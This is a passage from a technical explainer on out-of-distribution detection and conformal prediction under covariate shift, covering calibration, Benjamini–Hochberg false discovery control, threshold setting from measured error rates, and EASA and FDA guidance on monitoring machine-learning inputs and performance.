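The additive rule gives the lowest cost in three of the four rows, but with the wrong novelty score it does considerably worse than softmax probability alone. On ImageNet, the version with the residual was the best method on five of eight foreign datasets and worse than softmax probability on the other three. The multiplicative form of SIRC is hurt less by a poor novelty score, which is a practical reason to use it even though it isn't optimal in theory.

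### What conformal p-values guarantee

Some statistical guarantees need no assumptions about foreign inputs, but they cover less. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, turn any novelty score $S$ into a p-value by comparing a new input with $n$ ordinary inputs set aside for calibration:

$$u(x)=\frac{1+\#\{i:\,S(x_i)\ge S(x)\}}{n+1}.$$

If 19 of 999 calibration inputs score at least as high as the new one, its p-value is $20/1000=0.02$. An ordinary new input is equally likely to hold any rank among the 1,000, so flagging inputs with p-values of 0.05 or less will flag at most 5% of ordinary inputs on average. As *ConfHit* (2026) explains, this requires the score to be independent of the calibration inputs, and the new input to be exchangeable with them, meaning their order carries no information.

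The guarantee holds however bad the density model is. Even a random number used as the novelty score would satisfy it, though it would also flag only 5% of foreign inputs.

Like the earlier rates from held-out data, the 5% false-alarm rate is an average over possible calibration sets. Bates and colleagues therefore derive a bound on the rate that holds for every threshold at once, given the calibration set in use. They also prove that p-values sharing a calibration set are positively dependent, which makes it possible to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged inputs that are ordinary.

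This can help a great deal when strange inputs are rare. In the first worked example, with 990 ordinary inputs and ten strange ones, about five flags in six were false. Suppose we have 999 calibration inputs and all ten strange inputs score above every one of them, so each strange input has a p-value of 0.001. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for many simultaneous tests, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $0.1k/1000$, then flags the inputs with the $k$ smallest p-values. Here it typically flags about 11 inputs, one of them falsely.

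None of these guarantees covers errors on the inputs that pass. In the two-class example, an input at 0 has the highest density, so its p-value is about 1, yet the classifier is wrong there half the time.

### Prediction intervals when the inputs shift

Conformal prediction uses labelled calibration data to bound the predictor's errors directly. For a regression model, one measures the absolute error on 999 held-out examples and takes the 900th smallest. An interval extending that far on either side of a new prediction contains the true outcome at least 90% of the time, if new examples come from the same distribution.

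Tibshirani and colleagues extended conformal prediction to covariate shift in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019). They weight each calibration error by $w(x_i)=p_{\text{new}}(x_i)/p(x_i)$, the density ratio Shimodaira used to weight training examples. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) notes that the intervals shrink if easy inputs become more common and widen if difficult ones do.

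The new input also receives a weight. Its own error is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite. The new input's share of the total weight is

$$\frac{w(x)}{w(x)+\sum_i w(x_i)}.$$

If this share exceeds 10%, no finite interval can contain 90% of the weight, so the 90% interval covers every possible outcome. The table shows the effect of moving the centre of the inputs when there are 999 standard normal calibration inputs. The middle column estimates effective sample size with the large-sample form of a common rule of thumb, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares.

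| New centre | Effective share of the calibration data | New inputs with an unlimited interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | about 0.001% |
| 2 | 1.8% | about 10% |
| 6 | almost none | nearly all |

The method thus maintains its guaranteed coverage by abstaining on inputs far from the calibration data. This is sensible, and it happens even if the predictor is accurate there, as the straight line was at $x=6$. The theorem does not apply if new inputs can fall where calibration inputs never do, as *KMM-CP* (2026) states explicitly.

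Developers must also know the density ratio, as *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024) stresses. They can estimate it from unlabelled new inputs, but errors in the estimate can affect coverage. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) adds that weighting reduces the effective sample size, so coverage varies more from one calibration set to another.

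Guarantees for a particular calibration set can overstate this loss. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which the ratio is about 21 in one region and 0.99 elsewhere. A bound based on the largest ratio divides the size of the calibration set by about 21. With those values, the region holds only about 0.05% of the training inputs, and the rule of thumb gives an effective sample size of about 83% of the actual size.

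Coverage is also an average over new inputs. If the intervals never contained the true value for the most unusual 5% of inputs but contained it 95% of the time for the rest, overall coverage would still be about 90%.

### Setting the threshold from measured errors

A developer with labelled data from the place of use can estimate the probabilities in Chow's rule directly. They run the predictor and the detector on recent inputs, group the inputs into bands by novelty score and measure the error rate in each band. The system should abstain in the bands where the error rate exceeds $c$. If the error rate does not rise steadily with novelty, these bands may not be the most novel ones, and a single threshold would be the wrong choice. The developer can also fit a model that predicts errors from novelty and softmax confidence together. Neither method requires guessing $\pi$ or $q(x)$, because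 the local data already contain the actual mixture of inputs.

Estimating the error rate on flagged inputs can take many labels. In the earlier example, a sample of 500 inputs would contain about 50 flagged ones, with six errors. The estimated error rate would be 12%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 24%, so a hospital with $c=0.08$ could not tell whether it should reject flagged inputs. With 500 flagged inputs and 60 errors, the interval narrows to about 9% to 15%. Labelling all the flagged inputs and only a fraction of the others saves effort without biasing the estimates, as long as the developer computes the two groups' error rates separately.

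The measured rates can become wrong when the inputs change again. Suppose 80 of the 100 flagged scans show unusual anatomy, with a 5% error rate, and the other 20 come from a new scanner, with a 40% error rate. The overall error rate among flagged scans is then 12%. If the hospital buys more of these scanners and they produce 120 flagged scans instead of 20, the overall rate rises to 26%. If it gets rid of them, the rate falls to 5%, and at $c=0.08$ rejecting flagged scans is no longer worthwhile. The rate changes even though the threshold and the predictor stay the same, because the novelty score groups together inputs that are unusual for different reasons, and their proportions have changed.

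Keeping the calibration current requires new labels, but normal operation produces them only for rejected inputs, which people review. Nobody checks the accepted predictions unless the operator also audits a random sample of them. Small audits detect changes slowly. If a hospital checks 100 accepted scans a month and the error rate doubles from 4% to 8%, it will find an average of eight errors a month, but at the old rate it would still have found eight or more in about one month in 20.

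### What regulators ask for

In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning. In Objective EXP-05, EASA asks applicants to design a system that can monitor whether its inputs are within the boundaries of its operational design domain, the conditions in which its performance is guaranteed. The boundaries apply "both in terms of input parameter range and distribution".

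A range check alone would miss inputs such as the earlier $(2,-2)$. A change in distribution may be visible only across many inputs, each acceptable by itself. The concept paper gives detecting such drift as an example of continuous safety assessment, in which the applicant checks data from daily operation for deviations from expected behaviour. EXP-05 does not prescribe a density model, a threshold or a permitted false-alarm rate.

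The neighbouring objectives go beyond input monitoring. EXP-04 calls for an indication of confidence in the output, EXP-06 for a check that outputs stay within the specified performance boundaries, and EXP-07 for a check that confidence stays within the specified level. EXP-08 calls for applicants to record the monitoring results. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, EASA's guidance also covers monitoring the system's internal representation of the situation, but established methods exist only for inputs and outputs.

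These objectives are not binding, and EASA describes Issue 02 as neither definitive nor detailed guidance. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. It then released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to more advanced automation, and invited comments until 12 August 2026 (EASA, 2026). In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggested that regulators ask applicants how they detect and manage data drift and declining performance after deployment.

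The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices in January 2025. According to FDA Law Blog's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient* (2025), the guidance recommends monitoring a device's performance after it reaches the market and validating the device separately for relevant subgroups, including different clinical sites and data-acquisition equipment. Separate validation could reveal a problem like the new scanner's before release. HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* explains that performance can be particularly sensitive to changes in the inputs, and that patient populations and patterns of disease change over time. Performance monitoring measures errors directly, but a hospital may wait months for a confirmed diagnosis. An input monitor can flag a scan before anyone acts on the prediction.
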